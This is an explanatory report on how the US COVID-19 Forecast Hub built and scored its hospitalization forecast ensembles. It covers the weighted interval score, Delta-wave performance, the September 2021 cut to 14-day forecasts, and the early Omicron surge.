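# How COVID-19 Forecast Hub ensembles performed during the Delta and Omicron surges, and why surges break short-range hospitalization forecasts

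## The Forecast Hub, its ensembles and how forecasts are scored

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub was a public collection of short-range epidemic forecasts. Between April 2020 and May 2024, university groups, companies, government agencies and private individuals sent it weekly predictions of the COVID-19 cases, deaths and hospital admissions that each US state would report over the following weeks. The Hub combined the predictions for each outcome into a single forecast, called an ensemble, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the results on its website. Hospital admissions, which the Hub's files call incident hospitalizations, are new patients with confirmed COVID-19 who enter hospital in a day or week. The record of the admissions forecasts depends largely on two surges, or rapid rises and falls in infections, caused by the Delta variant in the summer of 2021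 and the Omicron variant the following winter.

### What teams sent each week

CDC created the Hub with the Reich Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Government agencies had already sponsored forecasting contests for influenza, dengue and Ebola, and the Hub adopted much of their approach. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that by May 2022 the Hub held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models. Any team could take part using any data and methods, as long as its file had the right format. Each file carried a time stamp, so evaluators can check that a forecast came before the events it describes.

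In a typical week, 11 teams forecast hospital admissions (the number ranged from 1 to 16) and 37 forecast new deaths. The admissions ensemble therefore combined far fewer models than the deaths ensemble, typically about a dozen.

Teams had to submit forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub by 3 p.m. Eastern time each Monday. The Hub then built its ensemble, CDC staff reviewed it, and CDC updated its public page on Thursday morning, according to the Hub's description of its weekly cycle. A 14-day forecast therefore had about 11 days left when the public saw it. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* page lists pandemic planning, resource allocation and social distancing among the decisions the forecasts were meant to inform. The Hub stopped taking submissions on 1 May 2024 and reopened that November in the form CDC's *Behind the Model* describes.

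A forecast's horizon is the number of days from the forecast date to the day being forecast. Under its technical instructions, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub accepted forecasts of daily admissions up to 130 days ahead, but its ensembles went no further than 28. The Hub also asked for unconditional forecasts, with uncertainty that covered all the reasonable possibilities. A team could not submit a forecast that assumed vaccination would go well, for example, or that no new variant would arrive.

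Each forecast represented that uncertainty with 23 quantiles for each state and day. A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. If the 0.9 quantile is 240, the model gives a 90% chance of 240 admissions or fewer. The levels were 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. The 0.5 quantile, or median, is the central forecast. The other 22 form 11 prediction intervals. For example, the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles bound a 50% interval, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound a 95% interval. A 28-day forecast therefore contains 644 numbers per state.

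The format has two gaps that matter in a surge. It gives no information about the shape of the forecast beyond the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, where a very steep rise may land. It also treats each day separately. Wide intervals on days 10 and 20 do not show whether the high values on both days belong to the same possible course of the epidemic, so readers cannot work out the probability of a given peak date from them.

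### The admissions data

Teams began forecasting hospital admissions in March 2020, but for most of that year there was no agreed count to score them against. According to its data notes, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub chose one on 1 December 2020, a state-by-state series from the US Department of Health and Human Services, available on HealthData.gov. The Hub summed confirmed adult and child admissions and left out suspected cases because hospitals defined them very differently. It also moved every figure back a day because the source lists the previous day's admissions, so 5 adults and 12 children listed under 30 October become 17 admissions on 29 October.

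The *Department of Health & Human Services* data page from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists Veterans Affairs, military and Indian Health Service facilities among the hospitals that the series omits. It also reports that the figures for about 80% of dates from November 2020 onward never changed after their first release, and that most corrections came within one to two weeks. The data as they stood on a given date are called a data vintage. A fair test of a forecasting method uses the vintage that forecasters had at the time, because a method tuned on corrected data has an advantage that it could not have had in real use.

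### Component models

A component model is one team's model whose forecasts go into the ensemble. Compartmental models divide the population into groups (in the simplest version, susceptible, infectious and recovered people) and calculate how many people move between them each day. To forecast admissions, modellers assume that some share of infected people enter hospital after a delay. These models can produce a peak on their own because infections slow as fewer people remain susceptible. Statistical models skip transmission and extrapolate from past counts, for instance using the recent growth rate or the usual relation between cases and later admissions. Machine-learning models, such as Georgia Tech's GT-DeepCOVID, also learn from past data but fit more flexible functions to more kinds of input. Many teams mixed these approaches. On 23 August 2021, in the middle of the Delta wave, CDC (2021)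 released admissions forecasts for California from eight component models, including GT-DeepCOVID and entries from Columbia and Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL).

### How the equal-weight ensemble works

The Hub builds the equal-weight ensemble by taking the median of the values that all eligible component models predicted. It does this separately for each state, target day and one of 23 quantile levels. Each model counts equally, whatever its past record.

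The table shows the calculation with invented forecasts from five models, at five of the 23 levels.

| | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 59 | 83 | 90 | 106 | 127 |
| Model B | 70 | 90 | 97 | 110 | 140 |
| Model C | 75 | 94 | 100 | 115 | 138 |
| Model D | 66 | 88 | 108 | 124 | 160 |
| Model E | 150 | 260 | 340 | 450 | 700 |
| **Median of the five** | **70** | **90** | **100** | **115** | **140** |
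| Mean of the five | 84 | 123 | 147 | 181 | 253 |

The ensemble's values come from different models at different quantile levels, here from B and C. Model E has almost no effect on the median. If a typing error changed E's central forecast from 340 to 3,400, the ensemble's central forecast would stay at 100, while the mean of the models' central forecasts would rise from 147 to 759.

The Hub's first ensembles, for deaths, used the mean. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's page on its ensembles dates the switch to the median to the week of 28 July 2020. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) attributes the switch to wildly high or low forecasts that teams occasionally submitted because of software errors, wrong assumptions or odd values in the input data. The first ensemble for admissions followed in the week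 of 7 December 2020 and used the median from the start. The median protects against a lone model that is wrong about a surge, but it also ignores a lone model that is right about one.

For a time, the Hub also screened admissions forecasts before combining them. From February 2021, a model's average central forecast for the first seven days had to lie within four standard deviations of the past week's average admissions in that state, with the standard deviation calculated from the latest 14 days. This excluded absurd forecasts, but it could also have excluded a correct forecast of a very abrupt rise. The Hub dropped the rule in the week of 19 July 2021, as the Delta wave was building.

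### Four ensembles with similar names

By late 2021 the Hub and CDC were producing four ensembles a week, and evaluations do not always use the same one.

| Hub name | How it combined admissions forecasts | Horizon | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | Equal-weight median | 28 days, cut to 14 in September 2021 | Official forecast |
| COVIDhub-4_week_ensemble | Equal-weight median | 28 days | Research |
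| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | Weighted median of the ten models with the best recent scores | 28 days | Research |
| COVIDhub_CDC-ensemble | Values from the 4-week ensemble | Set by CDC from recent performance | Produced under CDC's rules |

The first two are both the equal-weight ensemble, but they differ slightly in which models they include. A model had to cover every horizon of an ensemble to enter it, so one that stopped at 25 days was included in the 14-day version but not the 28-day one. The third is the weighted ensemble. *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts* (2020) shows that Hub researchers had been testing this kind of weighting for some time.

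All the files were public, but the Hub did not recommend them all. It warned that the 4-week and weighted ensembles had shown "unreliable performance at longer horizons" for cases and admissions, and that health officials should not base decisions on them. Evaluations of the Hub's Omicron forecasts at three or four weeks therefore use forecasts that came with this warning.

### The baseline

A forecast error means little without something to compare it with. The Hub's yardstick was a baseline, a naive forecast that carries the last observed value forward with uncertainty around it. Ray and colleagues describe the version for weekly counts as a random walk:

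$$Y_t = Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the count in week $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random change. The Hub built a pool of plausible changes from every past week-to-week difference in the state, along with the same differences with the sign reversed. If past changes were +10, −5 and +20, the pool holds ±5, ±10 and ±20. Adding the pool's quantiles to the latest count gives the forecast for one week ahead. Repeating the step gives forecasts for later weeks, with wider intervals each time. The Hub set any quantile below zero to zero.

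Because the pool is symmetric, the baseline's central forecast is always the last observed value, with a rise and a fall equally likely. That forecast is bound to be too low during a steep climb, but near a peak it has an advantage over models that project growth. The Hub added a baseline for admissions only in September 2021, so it had none while admissions climbed that summer.

### Coverage

The simplest check on a probabilistic forecast is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a prediction interval. For $N$ forecasts with lower ends $l_i$, upper ends $u_i$ and outcomes $y_i$,

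$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(l_i \le y_i \le u_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A well-calibrated set of 95% intervals contains about 95% of outcomes. Some misses are normal: with more than 50 states and territories, even a perfect forecaster should see about one outcome a week fall outside its 98% intervals.

Coverage doesn't measure how wide the intervals are. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022), a study of the Hub's death forecasts, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome at least 95% of the time during selected waves in Louisiana and Michigan. But the intervals were very wide, and the central forecasts were first too low and then too high, so they would have been of little use to a hospital planner.

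### The weighted interval score

The main score in the Hub's evaluations rewards narrow intervals and penalizes misses in a single number. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, calls this weighted interval score (WIS) the "de facto standard" in epidemiology. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for the Hub. They begin with the score of one interval. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$,

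$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u).$$

The first term is the interval's width. The second applies when the outcome falls below the interval (overprediction) and the third when it falls above (underprediction). A miss costs more for a 95% interval, where $\alpha = 0.05$, than for a 50% interval, where $\alpha = 0.5$. WIS then combines $K$ intervals with the error of the median $m$:

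$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The Hub used $K = 11$ intervals, but two are enough to show how the score works. In this example, the ensemble from the table above has a median of 100, a 50% interval of 90–115 and a 95% interval of 70–140, and 150 patients arrive.

- The median is 50 too low, and half of that is 25.
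- The 50% interval is 25 wide and the outcome lies 35 above it, so its score is 25 + 4 × 35 = 165. The weight is 0.25, which gives 41.25.
- The 95% interval is 70 wide and the outcome lies 10 above it, so its score is 70 + 40 × 10 = 470. The weight is 0.025, which gives 11.75.

The three terms add up to 78, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 31.2. After weighting, each miss counts as the plain distance from the outcome to the interval, which makes the score easy to split:

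| | Width | Underprediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 50% interval | 6.25 | 35 | 41.25 |
| 95% interval | 1.75 | 10 | 11.75 |
| Sum | 8 | 70 | 78 |
| Divided by 2.5 | 3.2 | 28 | 31.2 |

Nearly all of the score comes from forecasting too low. The split is useful for diagnosing surges, but its labels can mislead. Both *EpiFlow* and the mortality study use "underprediction" for the term that covers outcomes *below* the interval, where the forecast was too high.

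WIS is in the units of the data, here admissions. A forecast of 100 with no uncertainty would have scored 50, its absolute error, so including uncertainty improved the ensemble's score. The mean of the five models would have scored 8.1, because Model E's forecast brought the mean closer to the surge. If 100 patients had been admitted instead, the median ensemble would have scored 3.2 and the mean 26.1.

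WIS is also a proper score, meaning that forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they actually believe. The older logarithmic score is proper too, but it uses only the probability given to the exact outcome, which a list of quantiles doesn't provide. The two scores can rank forecasts differently when both miss badly. Bracher and colleagues compare a broad forecast centred near 60 with a narrower one centred near 80, when the outcome is 190. The first has the better logarithmic score because its tail is slightly heavier, while the second has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was closer. For forecasts of hospital beds, it seems better to reward closeness.

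### Relative WIS and the size of the epidemic

If every number in the worked example were ten times larger, the WIS would also be ten times larger, at 312. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024) notes that WIS is highly correlated with the size of the observed and forecast values, and Bracher and colleagues point out that large states and busy weeks dominate its average. They defend this on the grounds that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although both are off by half. Still, this scaling means that a rise in WIS during a surge may reflect worse forecasting, a bigger epidemic or both.

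Relative WIS corrects for this by dividing a forecast's average WIS by the baseline's on the same targets, so that values below 1 are better than the baseline. A complication arises when teams skip weeks, since a team that sat out a surge would look good. Ray and colleagues therefore compare models in pairs, each time using only the forecasts that both made:

$$\theta^m = \left(\prod_{m'=1}^{M}\frac{\text{mean WIS of } m}{\text{mean WIS of } m'}\right)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS of } m = \frac{\theta^m}{\theta^{\text{baseline}}}$$

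$M$ is the number of models. When no forecasts are missing, the formula reduces to the simple ratio.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 patients arrive on a quiet day, and the baseline has a median of 98, a 50% interval of 88–108 and a 95% interval of 68–128. The baseline scores 3.0 and the ensemble from the example scores 3.2, for a relative WIS of 1.07. On a surge day 150 patients arrive, and the baseline is still centred on an earlier count of 80, with intervals of 70–90 and 50–110. The baseline scores 56.6 and the ensemble 31.2, for a relative WIS of 0.55. The ensemble beats the baseline only on the surge day, even though its WIS is almost ten times higher than on the quiet day and the outcome falls outside its 95% interval. Averaging each model's scores over both days before dividing gives a relative WIS of 0.58, close to the surge-day value because the surge-day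 scores are much larger.

The same thing happens as the horizon grows. In the mortality study, the baseline's average WIS rose from 35.8 at one week ahead to 70.1 at four weeks, and the number of models that beat it rose from 11 to 19. The lowest average WIS of any model rose from 24.9 to 39.9, but fell from 0.70 to 0.57 as a share of the baseline's score.

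## The Delta wave and the withdrawal of forecasts beyond two weeks

At the start of the Delta wave, there was little sign in hospital figures of the coming surge. According to ClickOrlando's *CDC projects increase in COVID-19 hospitalizations over the next month* (2021), hospitalizations had declined steadily since late April. But infections had begun to climb, from 11,300 a day on 23 June to about 23,600 on 12 July. Admissions soon rose too, nearly doubling between the last week of July and the last week of August before levelling off and then falling.

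The table lists the CDC admissions counts shown at White House press briefings, starting with the *COVID-19 Press Briefing* (2021) of 2 August. Some weeks overlap because the briefings came at irregular intervals. Each change is relative to the preceding seven days.

| Week in 2021 | Average admissions a day | Change | Briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–30 July | 6,244 | +40.8% | White House, 2 August |
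| 27 July–2 August | 7,348 | +41.1% | White House, 5 August |
| 3–9 August | 9,712 | +31.3% | White House, 12 August |
| 15–21 August | 11,337 | +1.6% | White House, 24 August |
| 24–30 August | 12,189 | −1.1% | White House, 2 September |
| 1–7 September | 11,754 | −4.1% | White House, 10 September |
| 8–14 September | 11,165 | −5.7% | White House, 17 September |
| 27 September–3 October | 7,464 | −14.6% | White House, 6 October |

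Growth fell from about 40% a week to almost nothing in three weeks. Any forecast made in early August for early September depended on when that slowdown would happen.

### Four-week forecasts and what followed

On 12 July, when admissions were still low, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021) gave a 95% interval of 2,081 to 10,780 admissions for 9 August. The Nation Thailand's *U.S. COVID-19 hospitalizations, deaths likely to increase in next 4 weeks* (2021) reported the forecast that CDC published on 11 August. Fox 5 DC's *COVID-19 hospitalizations could hit 32,000 a day, CDC forecast says* (2021) reported the next week's forecast, which combined forecasts from eight modelling groups. The table compares each forecast with average daily admissions over a week that includes its target day.

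| Submitted | Target day | 95% interval | Reported average | Position in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July | 9 August | 2,081–10,780 | 9,712 | 88% of the way up |
| 9 August | 6 September | 9,600–33,300 | 11,754 | 9% of the way up |
| 16 August | 13 September | 9,000–32,800 | 11,165 | 9% of the way up |

All three averages fell inside their 95% intervals. The July outcome was near the top of its interval because admissions rose so fast, and the September outcomes were near the bottom of theirs because the rise stopped so soon. Three outcomes are too few to show that the intervals had the right width.

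The Hub forecast daily admissions, which are noisier than weekly averages. Hospitals reported 9,970 admissions on 9 August, close to the weekly average, but the first count for Saturday 21 August was only 8,713, in a week that averaged 11,337. So the count for 6 September, which was Labor Day, could have been nearer the bottom of its interval than one would infer from the weekly average, or even below the interval.

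A second source covers the following week. The American Hospital Association (2021) copied a cumulative total of 2,830,862 admissions up to 6 September from CDC's tracker, and the Association's next summary gave 2,910,103 up to 13 September. The difference averages 11,320 admissions a day, close to the White House figure. Data revisions also hardly affect the comparison. The average for 1–7 September rose from 11,754 to 11,836 in the week after its release.

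Forecasting that admissions would stay at their latest weekly average would have worked very badly in July and very well in August. Admissions averaged 4,436 a day in the week of 17–23 July, so even a forecast made at the end of that week would have been more than 5,000 a day too low for 9 August. The average was 11,162 in the week of 8–14 August and 11,165 a month later, so the same method would have been almost exactly right for 13 September. CDC said in its summary of the ensemble that admissions would likely increase over that period.

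By mid-September, admissions had begun to decline and the forecast interval had narrowed. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub forecast 5,032 to 15,306 admissions for 11 October, a range from a fall of more than half to a rise of about a third. Admissions averaged 7,464 a day in the week ending 3 October. Another week of decline at the same pace would have brought them to about 6,400, again inside the interval but in its lower part.

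### What a hospital could do with the intervals

When teams submitted the forecast for 6 September, US hospitals were admitting about 9,700 patients a day. The ensemble gave a 2.5% chance of fewer than 9,600 daily admissions, the bottom of its interval. A planner deciding whether to keep extra staff on could therefore conclude that a quick fall was unlikely.

The top of the interval was much harder to use. It was 3.4 times the current level and nearly twice the pandemic's highest daily count up to then, 17,963 admissions on 5 January 2021. For a hospital that admitted 10 COVID-19 patients a day, kept them six days on average, and followed the national trend, the interval would mean 10 to 34 admissions a day and, once occupancy had stabilized, about 60 to 200 occupied beds. The hospital could probably handle 60 beds with its existing staff, but 200 might mean cancelling surgery and opening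 new wards. National admissions rose by 21%, which would have meant about 73 beds.

The full forecast files were more useful than the interval alone. A hospital that would run out of beds at 20 admissions a day needs the probability of passing that level, which it could estimate from the 23 quantiles but not from the two ends of a 95% interval. Giving only the interval also encourages people to treat its extremes as predictions. The Fox 5 DC headline, for example, used the top of the range, a level that the ensemble gave only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. In the same article, Nicholas Reich, who led the Hub, said that some models were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and that reality was likely in the middle, but the outcome was near the bottom of the range.

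Conditions also varied widely between places, which the national figures did not show. The mid-August forecasts predicted that admissions would rise nationally but fall slightly in Florida, Texas and Arkansas, which were then seeing record numbers. Ambulance crews in Seminole County, Florida, were waiting from 45 minutes to more than two hours to hand over patients, instead of the usual 20 minutes. A hospital there needed to know how soon its own admissions would fall, which it could not learn from the national range.

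Local forecasts can be much closer to what a hospital needs. *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges* (2024) tested a system that predicted admissions up to 14 days ahead at each of five hospitals, and reported that its daily predictions were off by 1.3 patients on average between July 2021 and May 2023. The authors consider this accurate enough to be valuable for decisions. However, the average is weak evidence about surges because it includes many quiet months when few patients arrived and large errors were hardly possible.

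### Why errors grow with the horizon

The August intervals were so wide because infections multiply. While an epidemic grows at a steady rate, admissions follow

$$H(t) = H_0\,e^{rt},$$

where $H_0$ is the current number of admissions a day, $t$ is the number of days ahead and $r$ is the daily growth rate. At $r = 0.05$, admissions rise by about 5% a day and double in 14 days. Now suppose that a forecaster knows $H_0$ exactly but sets the growth rate too high by $\delta$. The forecast $\hat{H}(t)$ then exceeds the outcome by a factor of

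$$\frac{\hat{H}(t)}{H(t)} = \frac{H_0\,e^{(r+\delta)t}}{H_0\,e^{rt}} = e^{\delta t}.$$

The true growth rate cancels out, so only the size of the mistake and the horizon matter. The table shows what happens if 100 patients a day keep arriving while the forecaster expects growth.

| | 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast divided by outcome, $\delta = 0.05$ | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
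| Forecast admissions, $\delta = 0.05$ | 142 | 201 | 286 | 406 |
| Error in patients, $\delta = 0.05$ | 42 | 101 | 186 | 306 |
| Error in patients, $\delta = 0.005$ | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 |

With a growth error of 0.05 a day, the error in patients is seven times larger at 28 days than at 7, although the horizon is only four times longer. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts that are too low. If admissions start at 100 and grow at 0.05 a day, they reach 406 after four weeks, while a flat forecast stays at 100.

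Forecast errors compound little in a stable period. If daily admissions move between 90 and 110 with no trend, a flat forecast of 100 is never off by more than 10, whether it reaches one week ahead or four. Months of good four-week forecasts in such a period are therefore almost no evidence of how the same method will perform when growth changes. An error in the starting level also does less harm than an error in the growth rate, because a forecast that starts 10% too high will still be 10% too high on day 28 if its growth rate is right.

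A growth error of 0.05 a day is realistic for Delta, because growth fell from 0.049 a day at the end of July, a 41% weekly rise, to 0.002 by 15–21 August. A forecaster who had extended the 41% rise for four weeks would have predicted about 29,100 admissions a day for 24–30 August, 2.4 times the actual average of 12,189. The factor is below the 4.1 that a constant error of 0.05 a day would produce, because it depends on average growth over the four weeks, and growth slowed gradually instead of stopping at once.

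The August interval looks less extreme when expressed as weekly growth. Admissions would have had to grow by an average of between zero and about 36% a week to go from 9,712 a day to between 9,600 and 33,300 in four weeks. They had just grown 31% in a week, and at that rate they would have reached nearly 29,000 a day. Nobody could be sure when the growth would end. A much narrower interval would have required a confident prediction of the turning point, which would have been dangerous if wrong.

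Errors averaged over a whole wave rise less steeply with forecast horizon than in the worked example, because the average includes weeks when growth hardly changed. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) found that the equal-weight ensemble's central forecasts for Delta missed by about 30 admissions per state at 7 days and 89 at 28 days. That is a threefold increase, compared with a sevenfold increase in the worked example.

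### The September 2021 review

During the wave, the Hub's leaders began to doubt whether they should publish the longer forecasts. Reich, Tibshirani and two colleagues, a group that included the Hub's leaders, reviewed its ensemble forecasts for the states. They checked whether 95% intervals consistently contained about 95% of outcomes, and whether the ensemble consistently beat the baseline on WIS.

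| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, one week ahead | 89–92% | 89–92% | 89–92% |
| Change in coverage at longer horizons | Steepest fall, to below 80% at three and four weeks | Fall between the other two | Smallest fall, to 88% at four weeks |
| Sustained periods with coverage below 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative WIS as the horizon grows | Rises towards 1 | Rises towards 1 | Falls from 0.67 to 0.53 |
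| Weeks worse than the baseline | Several | Several | Almost none |

The 95% intervals were too narrow for every outcome and horizon except admissions one to four days ahead, where coverage had been slightly above 95% since December 2020. One week ahead, coverage was only slightly below 95% for all three outcomes. Misses also came in clusters, which was a larger problem. For cases and admissions, there were periods of several weeks when more than half the states fell outside their 95% intervals, especially at longer horizons.

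Some clustering of misses is normal, because states tend to rise and fall together. If they moved in perfect unison, a well-calibrated ensemble's 95% intervals would cover every state in 19 weeks out of 20 and no state in the other week. A single week with 50 misses is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting.

The ensemble compared more favourably with the baseline, with lower average WIS for admissions at every horizon. But its advantage shrank as the horizon grew, and in several weeks it did worse than the baseline, especially during Delta and at longer horizons. The mid-August forecasts, made near the peak, show how this can happen.

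Reich and colleagues caution that weekly comparisons between the ensemble and the baseline are hard to interpret for admissions. The baseline starts from the latest daily count, which depends partly on the day of the week and on reporting delays. If that count is unusually low, the whole baseline forecast is too low and the ensemble looks better than it should. If the count is unusually typical, the ensemble looks worse than it should. This affects the long-run average less than the result for any one week.

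### Why forecasts of deaths held up better

Death forecasts remained useful four weeks ahead, although their intervals were about as wide, relative to their lower ends, as those for admissions. For the week ending 7 August, the Hub's July forecast had a 95% interval of 760 to 3,915 deaths, and CDC's daily averages from around that time imply between 2,600 and 3,200. The forecast published on 11 August gave 3,300 to 12,600 deaths for the week ending 4 September, and CDC's averages imply about 8,500. Deaths therefore fell near the middle of the August forecast's interval, whereas admissions fell near the bottom of theirs. These are only two weeks, and the Hub scored deaths against a slightly different count from Johns Hopkins University, but the longer record is consistent with this result.

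That record comes from *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, which covers 79 weeks up to October 2021. Across one to four weeks ahead, the ensemble's relative WIS was 0.61, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. It beat the baseline, a flat forecast, in every location. At four weeks ahead, it also beat the baseline in every week of the study. Its four-week forecasts would still have looked poor to a planner in early December 2020, when its average WIS peaked at 111.7 and 15 of the 26 other models did better.

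In the four waves the study examined closely, one of them Delta, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In the waves selected for North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. The same errors occurred in the admissions forecasts, where they were more severe and persistent.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. The mortality study suggests that deaths may be easier to predict because they lag behind other indicators. Many of the people who will die in the next two or three weeks are already infected, and some are already in hospital, so recent cases and admissions help predict those deaths. Admissions follow infection sooner. Early in the pandemic, patients entered hospital about five days after their symptoms began, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite.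 Symptoms usually begin within days of infection, so most people who will enter hospital four weeks from now have yet to catch the virus. A four-week admissions forecast is therefore largely a forecast of future infections, whose growth is uncertain.

### The forecaster's dilemma

It is tempting to judge an epidemic forecast by its worst moments, since those are the weeks when hospitals most need it. But this can make a good forecaster look bad. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate the problem with a simulation. Each outcome $Y$ is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$ and pure chance:

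$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{1}{3}\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(a, b)$ is a normal distribution with mean $a$ and variance $b$. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and predicts it. A second forecaster knows only the long-run average, zero, and always predicts that. A third, called the extremist, knows $\mu$ but always adds 2.5 to it. All three were scored on 10,000 outcomes, and then on only the largest 5% of them.

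| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes but the best among the largest ones, because very large outcomes usually result from good luck as well as a high $\mu$. When the outcome is 2, for instance, $\mu$ is only 0.67 on average, so the perfect forecast appears to be 1.33 too low, although no one could have predicted the difference. The extremist's average forecast is 3.17, only 1.17 too high.

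This also creates a bad incentive. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after an extreme event do best by exaggerating its probability, since nobody checks their false alarms. In an epidemic, a team that predicted a huge surge every week would look accurate in the weeks that people later picked out as surges. The mortality study likewise warns against judging models only at turning points.

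The national Delta forecasts described above are open to this objection, since they come from a wave that stands out only in hindsight. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what they predicted instead of by what happened. For admissions, that would mean taking all the weeks in which the ensemble projected a steep rise and checking how often one followed. This test doesn't favour a forecaster who tends to predict extremes, because it also counts false alarms.

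Reich and colleagues accepted that a calibrated ensemble will sometimes have a week of low coverage. But they thought that low coverage over several consecutive weeks, and in several distinct waves, showed that the intervals were systematically wrong at some horizons.

The evidence from consecutive failures is the weaker part of this reply, because at a long horizon they can all come from one surprise. Suppose growth had stopped without warning on 15 August. The 28-day forecasts made on 19 July, 26 July, 2 August and 9 August would all have missed it, because each was made before that date for a day after it. Among the 7-day forecasts, only the one made on 9 August would have been affected. Four bad weeks in a row at 28 days may therefore be only one piece of evidence. Failures in separate waves are more convincing, since they require separate surprises. The dilemma does not apply to the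 overall coverage figures, because they include every week, calm or not.

### The rule and the cut to 14 days

The Hub's leaders had no criteria for withdrawing a forecast. After looking at the plots of coverage and relative WIS, they settled on an informal rule: a forecast was too unreliable to publish if its 95% intervals covered fewer than half the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the forecasts they withdrew had failed this test.

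A rule chosen after seeing the results is weaker evidence. A limit of four weeks, or of 60% coverage, might have led to a different cut-off, and the paper acknowledges that no standard had been set beforehand. The rule is also harder to pass at long horizons, since one surprise can cause four consecutive failures at 28 days. But the rule is lenient about coverage. An ensemble could pass even if its 95% intervals contained only 60% of outcomes every week, so it is hard to argue that forecasts that failed were well calibrated, whatever the exact threshold.

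The Hub withdrew its longer forecasts in two steps, starting with cases. CDC was already warning in August that too many outcomes were falling outside the case forecasts' intervals, and on 6 September the Hub shortened case forecasts from four weeks to two. On 27 September it reduced case forecasts to one week and admissions forecasts to 14 days. The authors report that examining individual days also supported the 14-day limit for admissions. Death forecasts still extended to four weeks. Longer case and admissions forecasts continued only in the Hub's research files, and CDC used its own changing criteria to decide what to show each week.

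Another option was to widen the intervals. Reich and colleagues were starting to explore adjustments based on the ensemble's past errors, which could bring coverage closer to 95%, but they warned that the resulting intervals might be too wide to inform decisions. The intervals in the August forecasts were already almost too wide to be useful. They contained the weekly averages only because they ranged from no growth to a tripling.

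The cut also meant less warning of a surge. In July, when hospitalizations had been falling for more than two months, the four-week forecast had included the possibility of more than 10,000 admissions a day by 9 August, and the actual number was nearly that high. Under the new limit, the same forecast would have stopped at 26 July. The value of that earlier warning depends on how many false alarms came with it, and the wide August intervals suggest there could have been many.

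The authors left open the possibility of restoring the longer forecasts. They noted that forecasts three or four weeks ahead could look accurate for many months and then fail for a sustained period, so accuracy during a calm period would not be enough. They would probably need to see good forecasts during both the rise and the fall of another wave before changing their minds.

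## The Omicron wave: forecasts of the rise and the peak

Hospital admissions rose much faster in the Omicron wave than in the Delta wave, and peaked sooner. In mid-December 2021, US hospitals were admitting about 7,800 COVID-19 patients a day, slightly fewer than a week earlier. Four weeks later they were admitting about 21,500. Daily admissions peaked at about 23,000 on 12 January 2022, compared with a previous record of just under 18,000. By the second week of February, the daily average was below 10,000.

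The table shows the latest average that White House briefings gave for each week. Later briefings typically raised the first figure by about 1%.

| Week | Average admissions a day | Change | Briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 December | 7,945 | | White House, 22 December |
| 13–19 December | 7,802 | −2% | White House, 22 December |
| 20–26 December | 9,071 | +16% | White House, 5 January |
| 27 December–2 January | 14,917 | +64% | White House, 12 January |
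| 3–9 January | 19,768 | +33% | White House, 12 January |
| 10–16 January | 21,509 | +9% | White House, 26 January |
| 17–23 January | 19,963 | −7% | White House, 2 February |
| 24–30 January | 17,319 | −13% | White House, 9 February |
| 31 January–6 February | 13,236 | −24% | White House, 16 February |
| 7–13 February | 9,523 | −28% | White House, 16 February |

Growth went from 64% a week to below zero in three weeks, so four-week forecasts again depended on when it would end.

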